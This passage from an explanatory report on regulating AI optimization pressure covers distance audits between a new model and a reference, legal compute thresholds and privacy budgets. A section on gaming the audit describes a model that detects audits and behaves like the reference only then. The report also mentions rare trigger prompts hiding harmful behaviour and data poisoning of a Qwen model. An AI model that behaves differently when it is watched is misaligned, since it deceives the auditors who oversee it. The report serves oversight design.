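Before the new model exists, the developer names a reference model and deposits a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash should cover the parameters, the default instructions and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. An auditor can then confirm years later that the model the developer hands over is the one it named.

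*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the developer commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the test texts. A developer who knew the texts in advance could train the model to do well on them. In a distance audit, the rule could specify a public mix of prompts, such as 20% coding tasks and 10% medical questions, but the auditor would draw the actual prompts only after receiving the new model's hash.

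The new model then answers each prompt, with settings that don't change its probabilities. Many services lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or exclude improbable tokens. According to the documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the estimate it describes is unbiased only if the scored tokens come from the model being measured. In the first yes-or-no example, an auditor who always kept the more likely answer would see only yes, and would report 0.588 nats instead of 0.368. Excluding improbable tokens can also hide the rare outputs that matter most.

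Both models now score every output, including its written reasoning. The auditor can't realistically leave the reasoning out, because the probability of an answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. Including it is also the cautious choice, since the KL divergence between whole outputs is never smaller than the divergence between final answers. Text returned by a search engine or another tool drops out of the calculation because neither model generated it.

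Finally, the auditor averages the differences in log-probability and calculates an error range. Suppose the average over 900 prompts is 8 nats, with a standard deviation of 6 between prompts. The standard error is 6/√900 = 0.2 nats, so the 95% range is about 7.6 to 8.4. If the rule requires the top of the range to be under the limit, uncertainty counts against the developer, who then has a reason to pay for a larger sample. Adding prompts usually helps more than collecting extra answers to the same prompts, because extra answers don't reduce the error caused by differences between prompts.

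The hardware also adds some noise. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the log-probabilities it returned fluctuated. One cause is that other users' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic. An auditor should run both models on the same equipment and first measure the reference model's distance from itself, which would be zero without noise.

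### Choosing an estimator

There are several ways to turn a sampled output into an estimate of KL divergence. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three. If r is the reference's probability for the output divided by the new model's, they are

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The k1 estimator follows directly from the definition of the divergence. It is unbiased, but single values are often negative even though the true divergence never is, so an auditor needs many samples for the errors to average out. The k2 estimator is never negative but is biased. The k3 estimator adds r − 1 to k1. Since r averages 1 over the new model's outputs, this leaves the average unchanged, and it cancels much of the noise when the two models are close.

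Schulman tested all three on pairs of bell curves. The table gives the bias and the standard deviation of a single sample, both as multiples of the true value.

| Estimator | Bias at 0.005 nats | Spread at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Spread at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the true KL divergence is 0.005 nats, the k1 estimator needs 40,000 samples to bring its standard error down to a tenth of that value, while k3 needs about 200. At 0.5 nats, k1 needs 400 samples and k3 needs about 290.

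At the distances a budget would cover, k3 becomes much worse than k1. If the same bell curves are 10 nats apart, the standard deviation of a single sample is 4.5 nats for k1 and about 22,000 nats for k3. For most outputs r is close to zero, so k3 is about 1 nat below k1. The missing nat comes from a few outputs in a million to which the reference model assigns far more probability than the new one does. An audit of 1,000 outputs using k3 would usually report a little over 9 nats, and about one in 250 would report more than 30.

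Real models behave similarly. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compared GPT-2, a small model, before and after training it to write favourable film reviews. The true divergence was 6.76 nats. With one output for each of 512 prompts, k1 had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats. Applied to whole outputs, k3 averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in computing r, and its wide spread to negative reviews that the original model was likely to write and the trained model almost never wrote.

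They propose a better estimator. At each position in a sampled output, it uses the two models' probabilities for every possible next token to calculate the KL divergence exactly, then adds up the results. The total is unbiased, never negative, and never noisier than k1. In their test, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, so an auditor would need about half as many outputs for the same precision. The estimator requires the full list of next-token probabilities, which the models compute anyway but commercial services don't provide.

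Training software commonly applies k1 or k3 to each token and sums the results. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) confirms that both give unbiased estimates of the total, though some ways of using them as a training penalty push the model in the wrong direction. In the paper's experiments, adding k3 to the reward caused training to collapse. An auditor needs only the KL value, but the figure in a developer's log could come from any of these estimators, so a rule would have to name one.

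### Nats per token or nats per task

A distance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 100-token reply and 1,000 nats over a 100,000-token task, a realistic length for an agent working on software. A cap of 10 nats on that whole task would allow only 0.0001 nats per token.

A per-token limit also rewards padding. If a model moves 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer, its average is 0.01 nats per token. Adding 9,000 tokens of boilerplate that both models predict equally well lowers the average to 0.001, although the model has moved just as far. Cohen and colleagues advise watching the total, which avoids this problem. But a total cap loose enough for day-long agent tasks would hardly restrict short replies, so it seems sensible to set separate totals for different kinds of task, each with a stated maximum length. The caps should also specify nats as the unit, since 10 nats is 14.4 bits.

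### What sampling misses

Suppose one prompt in a million triggers a harmful behaviour. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000). To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to test about 3 million random prompts (the natural log of 20 divided by the rate) and find that none of them triggers the behaviour.

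Even a perfect measurement of the average distance would not reveal behaviour that appears only on rare trigger prompts. If the new model is 50 nats from the reference on one prompt in a million and identical everywhere else, the average distance is 0.00005 nats. Auditors should search for triggers deliberately, but an unsuccessful search doesn't provide a confidence level as a random sample does.

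The maximum probability ratio is harder still to audit, which is awkward because a cap on it gives a much stronger guarantee than a cap on KL. The largest ratio in a sample shows only that the true maximum is at least that large. There is a weaker version that an auditor could check. Fix a ratio c in advance, and suppose none of 3 million random outputs exceeds it. Then, with 95% confidence, at most one in a million of the new model's outputs does, and for any kind of harmful output

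new rate ≤ c × reference rate + 0.000001

This check would work best for short outputs, because in long ones a harmless preference between synonyms can push the ratio past any useful value of c.

### Other ways to compare two models

| Measure | What it detects | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| KL from samples | Average change in what the model writes | Both models, with token probabilities |
| CAPA | Changes in test answers, including which mistakes a model makes | Answers to test questions, ideally with probabilities |
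| Sameness tests | Whether two sets of outputs come from the same model | Samples from both models; some tests also need probabilities |
| Weight distance | How much training changed the parameters | Both sets of parameters |
| Feature comparison | Changes in how a model represents text internally | Both sets of parameters and the activations |

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced CAPA, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, and it is among the behavioural measures that Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss for modified models. It applies to multiple-choice tests:

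CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over questions. For each question it is the sum, over the options, of one model's probability times the other's. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by luck:

expected = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1/(options − 1)

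where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option.

Two models that are always certain of their answers and right on 80% of four-option questions have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they make exactly the same mistakes, CAPA is 1. If they fail on the same questions but pick different wrong options, observed agreement is 0.8 and CAPA is 0.42. Both models' accuracy is 80% in either case.

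CAPA is an odd measure of change because a model can score 0 against itself. For example, a model that gives 80% to the correct option on every question, and splits the rest evenly, has an observed agreement with itself of 0.653, so its CAPA with itself is 0. An auditor would therefore have to compare the new model's score against the reference with the reference's score against itself. CAPA also can't measure what happens in long free-form tasks.

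A narrower test checks only whether two sources are serving the same model. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the auditor collects outputs from both sources and checks whether tokens match less often between the sources than within each one. With about 10 samples for each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting changes such as reduced numerical precision. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. It could also detect that a model had been trained on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so a change in one area can leave traces in another.

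Log-probabilities make such tests far more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning from one output token, although lighter fine-tuning that adds a small set of extra parameters was hard to detect with every method they tried. Checking a service every hour this way would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities.

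The main complication is that honest providers also differ in their temperatures, penalties and hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, considers providers who secretly answer a tenth of requests with a cheaper model. After allowing for honest differences in settings, it found that two older tests, including Gao, Liang and Guestrin's, had no power with 200 requests. Its new test adjusts for any shift common to all the responses before counting the outliers. For the main substitute models, the new test caught the swap between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the settings. In one case, where the substitute was the previous release running on its developer's own platform, it never did. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had already reported that none of the methods tested could reliably detect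 8-bit versions of two models.

A sameness test is best used after the audit, to check that the model the public uses is the one the auditor measured. An auditor can't use it to determine how far a model has moved or whether the movement matters.

Anyone who has both models can easily compute the distance between their weights, but that distance is a poor guide to behaviour. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, can change the parameters a great deal without changing any output. The distance also doesn't show how the change is spread across parameters, since moving 25 million of them by 0.0001 each gives the same distance as moving one by 0.5. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image experiment, measures of parameter change predicted forgetting much less well than KL did.

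Comparing internal features might in principle reveal a dormant behaviour that no sampled output shows. Goel and colleagues prefer to compare outputs, because internal representations are noisy, hard to interpret, and inaccessible in models available only through a paid service. When Kaczér and colleagues penalised the distance between activations during training, misalignment hardly changed. For now, feature comparison is better suited to choosing what to investigate than to enforcing a limit.

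### Meeting the number without meeting its purpose

A legal limit on distance would give a developer under commercial pressure a reason to lower the measured figure, and the developer would have several ways to do it.

A developer can most easily understate the distance by choosing prompts on which the model has hardly changed. If the auditor draws the prompts after the developer commits to the model, the developer can't choose them directly, but may still know what kinds of prompts to expect and penalize distance only on those during training. Some of the prompts should therefore be secret and come from real use, and the limit on distance should apply to each category of prompt as well as to the average.

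A developer could also understate the distance by choosing a favourable reference, such as a checkpoint that already has most of the unwanted behaviour, or by resetting the reference between runs. Dated hashes prevent anyone from fabricating an earlier checkpoint afterwards, so the auditor can also measure the distance to older models.

A developer could pass the audit with one model and serve another, or add best-of-n selection afterwards. Tests that compare the public service with the audited model can catch some of this, especially if the developer has to disclose its settings. But the audit should cover the whole system that produces the answers. A system with a selection step doesn't provide the probability of its final output, so the auditor would have to work out the effect of the selection separately.

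The hardest case is a model that detects audits and answers like the reference model only during them. Prompts taken from real use make an audit harder to detect. The auditor could test for this behavior more directly by repeating the measurement on a sample of outputs the model wrote for real users, with suitable privacy protection.

### Checking the training records

An auditor needs training records, and some assurance that they are accurate, to find out how many versions the developer trained and discarded and which rewards could depend on the model's reasoning. Comparing the finished model with its reference doesn't reveal either.

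*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the basic method, which is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and retrains from one to the next. If the result doesn't match the later checkpoint, the record is false or incomplete. A developer could still cheat, for instance by submitting "training" code that overwrites the parameters with the expected values, hidden in the data. The verifier therefore also has to inspect the code and data.

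Honest results don't match exactly either, because different chips add numbers in different orders. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured this variation on ten types of chip and used it to set a tolerance. They compare the whole spread of differences in gradients, the updates that training computes for each parameter, instead of one total. In their test, a dishonest trainer nudged a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model towards chosen wrong answers, and 86% of the attempts succeeded when there was no check. With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, a check on total weight distance let every attempt through, while the OVIG check stopped them all. In a separate comparison, an attacked model met all ten of its targets while its overall accuracy changed by only 0.02 percentage points, so an ordinary benchmark would have missed the attack.

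For a run of a million steps, checking 5% of the record with a five-member committee would add an estimated 14.3% to the computation required. That run has 500 intervals, and the committee repeats 25 of them. It has about a 93% chance of finding at least one false interval if a tenth of them are false, but only a 5% chance if just one is. Su and colleagues rely on a financial deposit, which the trainer loses if caught, to make cheating unattractive even when the risk of being caught is small. Their language-model tests used supervised fine-tuning, and the 14.3% estimate is for a run that changes 25 million parameters. Reinforcement learning would be harder to replay, because the record would also need the outputs the model generated and the rewards they received.

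Repeating the work requires the developer to show someone its model and data. A zero-knowledge proof would instead let an auditor confirm that a computation is correct without seeing what went into it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that such proofs are much harder for training than for running a finished model. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image network. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cuts this to between 17 and 31 seconds, but only for training that adjusts a small add-on to the model. At 17 seconds a step, 10,000 steps would take 47 hours.

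Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving only how the finished model scores on the auditor's texts. For texts of 512 tokens, their proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main components of the calculation. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The same approach could prove the log-probabilities in a distance audit without revealing either model. At 131 seconds per proof, scoring 10,000 short outputs under two 13-billion-parameter models would take one machine about 30 days, though many machines could share the work.

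Such a proof would cover the scoring but not the sampling, so a developer could submit only outputs on which the two models agree. The auditor could address this by setting the random seed, the number that determines which tokens a model draws. With a fixed seed, an honest developer has almost no freedom over which outputs to submit. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes checks that share a seed from tests that only compare distributions.

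Records could also come from the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a proposal called FlexHEG, in which a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case would record how much computing and what data a training run used. FlexHEG could support claims that a developer did not carry out certain operations, which neither a finished model nor a voluntary record can establish.

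### The access auditors have now

Outside auditors usually see much less than a distance audit requires. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, they typically get only the public version of a model, and rarely the training data, code or documentation. Published claims don't make up for this limited access. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims by 12 developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them from what the developers had released.

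In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage had launched AVERI to promote independent audits of leading AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits with deep, secure access to private information. It defines four levels of assurance and recommends that audits include models that companies use only internally. Those models may already have moved a long way before any public release.

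By August, AVERI had worked on an audit with Google DeepMind using a secure enclave. This is a protected computing environment where an auditor can work with confidential material without taking it away. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no payment for the audit. An enclave would suit a distance audit well. The developer would load the reference and the new model, the auditor would supply the prompts, and only the distances and their error ranges would need to leave the enclave.

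## Existing legal limits on compute, model changes and privacy loss

Laws on the largest AI models impose extra duties on some developers based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but none of these laws sets a maximum. No law yet requires a developer to give an auditor two models so that the auditor can measure the distance between them.

### Three thresholds

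The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may seek an exemption from these duties by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by citing its safety measures. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

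California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Alston & Bird) and uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Under the text of the law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

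The text of New York's RAISE Act published by the State Senate has the same threshold. According to Davis Polk, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

| Law | Threshold | Later training that counts | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Fine-tuning, generating private training data, and other work that adds capability | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
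| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Publish reports, report incidents; large firms also need a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Disclose, report incidents; large firms also need a safety framework |

All three laws therefore count total compute across successive stages of training, just as a distance budget would have to count total movement. But they count an operation used for reinforcement learning against a flawed judge the same as one used to predict ordinary text.

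The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the main changes as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited uses, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office.

### Why compute works in law

California's SB 53 lists criteria for a good threshold. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training begins and outsiders can verify.

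Compute does fairly well on all of these. Developers reserve chips long before a large run, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. For a common type of language model, the Commission gives the approximation

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU threshold. The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main pretraining run and accepts an error of up to 30%. An outsider with access to the records could check the estimate against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

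Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that compute tends to rise with both capability and cost. A high threshold therefore spares most small firms, and a developer can't easily stay below it without giving up some capability. They recommend using compute only as a first filter to identify models for regulators to examine, because it is too rough a guide to risk to determine which safeguards a model needs.

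Distance has a different set of strengths.

| Question | Compute | Distance from a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer know it before training? | Yes, approximately | No, but it can set a limit and measure along the way |
| What does measurement take? | Records of chips and time, or a simple formula | Running both models on many prompts |
| Can an outsider check it? | Yes, with records of the hardware | Yes, with access to both models |
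| Do successive stages add up? | Yes | Not for KL; logs of maximum probability ratios give an upper limit |
| What can distort it? | Rules about what counts | The choice of prompts and reference |
| What does it track? | Capability, roughly | Change in outputs, whether harmful or not |

The lack of a forecast matters less for a cap than for a threshold. A company needs time to prepare for new duties that begin at 10²⁵ operations, but it can stay under a cap of 10 nats just by measuring the distance often enough to stop in time.

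Distance can also be the more precise of the two. In the earlier audit example, the sampling error was about ±5%, though a different mix of prompts could give a very different figure.

One disadvantage of a distance limit is its cost to small companies. A high compute threshold exempts them automatically, but a distance limit would not, because a cheap round of fine-tuning can move a model a long way.

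Verification of both measures is weaker in practice than in principle. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final bill dropped this requirement (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

### What a count of operations leaves out

The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and compute is a much worse proxy for optimization pressure. Fine-tuning a model on 10 million tokens after pretraining it on 15 trillion adds less than a millionth to its training compute, yet narrow fine-tuning was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned on unrelated subjects. Conversely, a developer could triple a model's training compute and cross a legal threshold by training it on more ordinary text, without using any reward.

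The Commission's counting rules come close to measuring selection in one case. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But the total is the same whether the ten are chosen at random or because a judge scored them highest. Keeping the top tenth shifts the distribution of examples by log 10, or 2.3 nats, before any training begins, while choosing at random shifts it by 0 nats.

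The rules don't count the compute used to train reward models, or to train a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one. A distance total that starts with the small model also leaves out the parent's training. Training compute doesn't include best-of-n selection after release, because that involves no training.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify how much a company must change another company's model to become a provider with duties of its own. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold, under which the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

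If the original model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff for a modification is a third of that, or 10²⁵ operations. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

The Commission made the threshold relative because each training token takes more operations in a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, the same fine-tuning data would count as a bigger change in a large model than in a small one. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes, but if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk.

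Few companies will cross this threshold. By the formula above, someone modifying a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train all of its parameters on more than 5 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly for the future. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that the original provider remains responsible for a model modified below the threshold, unless the modifier sells it under its own name or trademark.

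The rule does not cover a provider's retraining of its own model. The Commission dates a model's life from the start of its main pretraining run and treats everything the provider does to it afterwards as work on the same model. This prevents a provider from restarting its compute total by renaming a checkpoint, which is the equivalent of a reference reset. The Commission also still considers it the same model no matter how much reinforcement learning the original provider does or how differently the model then behaves.

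Chains of modifiers are another weak point. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they received, the last model has used about 2.2 times (1.3³) the original compute. Yet none of them crosses the one-third threshold if each compares its work only with the model it started from.

The Commission has kept the rule so far. Its *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in spring 2026, and in May its website listed only the July 2025 version of the guidelines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes another AI Office document, in which a modifier's duties depend on the level of modification and on who controls the resulting system. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

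Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), propose combining a compute threshold with a review of whether the modification adds or increases risks. This would catch a change that removes safeguards but uses little compute, though it would require more judgement than counting operations. They also point out that if the modified model produces something harmful, testers can check whether the original does the same when given the same input. This requires keeping a copy of the original, as does a distance audit.

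In California, developers must publish a new transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" model, and large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. Under the current law, a developer could base that decision on how far the model's behaviour has moved from that of the last reported model.

### A study that measures behaviour instead

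In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two ways to measure how far a model's behaviour has changed.

One method is to compare capability profiles. Testers give each model questions of known difficulty and find the hardest level it can handle in each of four cognitive domains. The other method is to compare the models' answers to individual questions using CAPA, the chance-adjusted measure of agreement described earlier.

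Comparing two models' capability profiles can give the opposite result from comparing their individual answers. If both models get 80% of the questions right at every level of difficulty but miss different questions, their capability profiles match while many of their answers differ. If a new model does far better than the old one on the hardest questions and answers the rest identically, its capability level rises even though few answers change.

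Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare capability profiles rather than individual answers when deciding whether a general-purpose model is new. The law defines these models by the wide range of tasks they can do, and comparing answers across that range would take too many tests to be practical. Profiles also help predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, and regulators could reuse the tests proposed for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose.

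To turn two profiles into one number, they add up the absolute differences:

distance = |new₁ − old₁| + |new₂ − old₂| + |new₃ − old₃| + |new₄ − old₄|

Suppose a model starts at level 3 in every domain. One update raises the first domain to 4, a distance of 1. The next raises the second domain to 5, a distance of 2. The final model is 3 away from the original, the sum of the two steps. The straight-line distance would be √5, or about 2.24, and the largest change in any single domain would be 2.

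They chose the measure because it is additive. The steps add up to the final distance when successive updates affect different capabilities or keep moving each one in the same direction. If an update reverses the one before it, the steps add up to more than the final distance.

For a cap, it matters more that the running total is never less than the true distance. All three measures meet this condition, because the direct distance between two points is never greater than the sum of the steps between them. KL divergence does not meet it, as the example of ten successive runs showed, so any of the three would be better for a regulator who wanted to add up separate reports.

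The preferred measure has a serious gap when used for safety, though, because a capability profile records what a model can do but not what it tends to do. If fine-tuning made a model hostile without changing its scores, its measured distance would be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that tendencies, and therefore risks, can change while capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave this for later work.

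They also treat better prompts, added tools and choosing among several outputs (best-of-n selection) as changes to the surrounding system, since none of these alters the model. A company could therefore add best-of-n selection without affecting the comparison. That is reasonable for deciding whether a model is legally new, but a limit on optimization pressure would have to cover this kind of selection.

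Testing every modified model is moderately burdensome, so the study also considers easier-to-measure signs of change, including money spent, compute, the amount and variety of data, and the number of parameters changed. None has a known relationship to behaviour that holds for every method. Removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so a small amount of training might destroy a safeguard but would barely teach a new language.

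Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running experiments on one method of modifying models at a time. For quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with less precision, researchers could compress several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and measure how each model's profile changes. If the number of bits reliably predicted the change, regulators could set a threshold in bits. They suggest starting with the most popular methods, such as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that train only a small set of added parameters.

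The experts whose work the Joint Research Centre published leave the thresholds to policymakers, partly because they lack data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. These experts also advised on the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, but the guidelines use a compute threshold.

### Changes agreed in advance

The AI Act already requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified and assessed beforehand do not count.

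Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether general-purpose models could use the same exemption. That would require a bound, set in advance, on how much a model's behaviour can change. They doubt anyone will find one soon, because the effect of further training depends on data the provider hasn't seen yet.

Since December 2022, US federal law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again. In its December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits, including the combined effect of all the changes.

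Suppose a program finds tumours in lung scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new machines, provided that it still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a separate test set. If the new version finds only 88%, the manufacturer keeps the old one, so nobody has to predict what retraining will do. A distance cap could work the same way.

US law also comes close to banning reference resets for medical devices. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan, so a version modified through permitted updates cannot become the baseline for the next product.

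The comparison with AI models has limits. A tumour detector performs one task, and testers can count its mistakes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that general-purpose systems usually have no assessed baseline because nobody has approved them for a particular purpose. A distance budget could use a stored model as the baseline, but choosing that model would not show that it was safe.

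Even a change that stays within its plan can do harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risks before surgery and another uses those scores to set how sensitive its alarms are afterwards. A planned update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives a different range of scores from the one its makers tested, so it may miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. Measuring each system against its own reference would not reveal this problem.

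CERRE also suggests that the AI Office could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it warns that the checks would add to companies' costs. The EU would then be keeping a rough running total of changes, based on legal judgement instead of a number.

### Privacy loss as a budget

The closest existing parallel to a distance budget comes from statistics. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. An agency adds random noise to its figures so that, for any two databases that differ in one person's record and any possible result,

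probability with one database ≤ e^ε × probability with the other

The privacy-loss budget, ε (epsilon), caps the natural log of the maximum probability ratio, so it is the same kind of limit that a quantilizer satisfies.

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever taken illegal drugs, and each person secretly randomizes their answer, telling the truth three quarters of the time and lying otherwise. Someone who has taken drugs is three times as likely to say yes as someone who has not, so ε is log 3, or about 1.1. If the survey asks again with fresh randomness, someone who has taken drugs is nine times as likely to say yes both times, so ε is about 2.2. Privacy budgets add up over repeated uses, just as the logs of maximum probability ratios add up over training runs.

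Differential privacy also limits how much the ratio can change in either direction, whereas a quantilizer limits only increases. A two-way cap could therefore catch training that suppresses evidence. In the earlier example, a model's remarks about a bad habit fall from 1% of its outputs to 0.01%. That drop would count as a factor of 100, or 4.6 on the natural log scale.

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. Federal law requires it to keep people's answers confidential but sets no value for ε, the privacy-loss budget, so the Bureau chose one. It released trial versions of the data with budgets of 4.5 and 12.2. In June 2021, after many users complained about inaccurate figures, it settled on 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts. Of this, 17.14 went to data about people and 2.47 to data about housing.

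A budget of 17.14 allows a probability ratio of about 28 million. In the worst case, someone who thought a fact about a person had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could become 97% sure of it. McSherry told *Wired* in 2017 that values much above one are not very reassuring. The log scale makes the Bureau's concession look smaller than it was, since going from 4.5 to 19.61 multiplies the permitted ratio by more than 3 million.

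The worst-case privacy loss may be far above the typical loss, however. The Bureau's method adds noise that roughly follows a bell curve, and the formal limit of 17.14 allows a one-in-ten-billion chance that the loss exceeds it. The same method keeps the average privacy loss, measured by KL divergence, to about 2.6 nats for the data about people. A regulator setting a distance budget would also have to choose whether to limit the average or the worst case.

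Other critics thought the Bureau was adding too much noise. *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) found that the trial data tended to undercount racially and politically mixed areas. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method, and a federal court turned down its request in June 2021.

The two sides also disagreed about the privacy risk. The Bureau had used published tables from the 2010 census to reconstruct a record for every resident, and 46% of these records exactly matched the confidential originals. By linking the reconstructed records to commercial data, it correctly identified about 17% of the population. Ruggles and Van Riper (2022), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, replied that the Bureau had not checked how many matches would occur by chance.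 Their simulation suggested that random guessing would have produced most of the matches.

Neither dispute was about how to calculate ε. The Bureau designed the noise, so it could use the noise's known distribution to prove a limit on total privacy loss, then divide that total among its tables. AI developers have no comparable proof for a trained model and must estimate distance from samples. The Bureau's experience suggests that choosing the limit is the hardest decision even with a sound measure, because people who want better data will disagree with people who want more privacy.

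## What a rule on optimization pressure could require

Besides setting a limit, a regulator would have to decide who measures the distance each model has moved and what a laboratory must do when it reaches the limit. Alternatively, a rule could set no limit and only require laboratories to publish that distance.

The table lists four designs, from least to most strict. They are meant for comparison and do not summarize any bill or company policy, though parts of them resemble what companies already do.

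| Design | Who measures | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | The laboratory, with spot checks by an auditor | Nothing, because there is no limit |
| Test trigger | The laboratory, during training | Training pauses until the model passes new safety tests |
| Evidence-based limit | The laboratory, while an auditor checks both the distance and the evidence about the reward | Training stops until the laboratory shows that its reward has improved |
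| Fixed legal cap | An auditor who answers to a regulator | Training stops for good, and the laboratory may release only a version within the cap |

### Three runs at an invented laboratory

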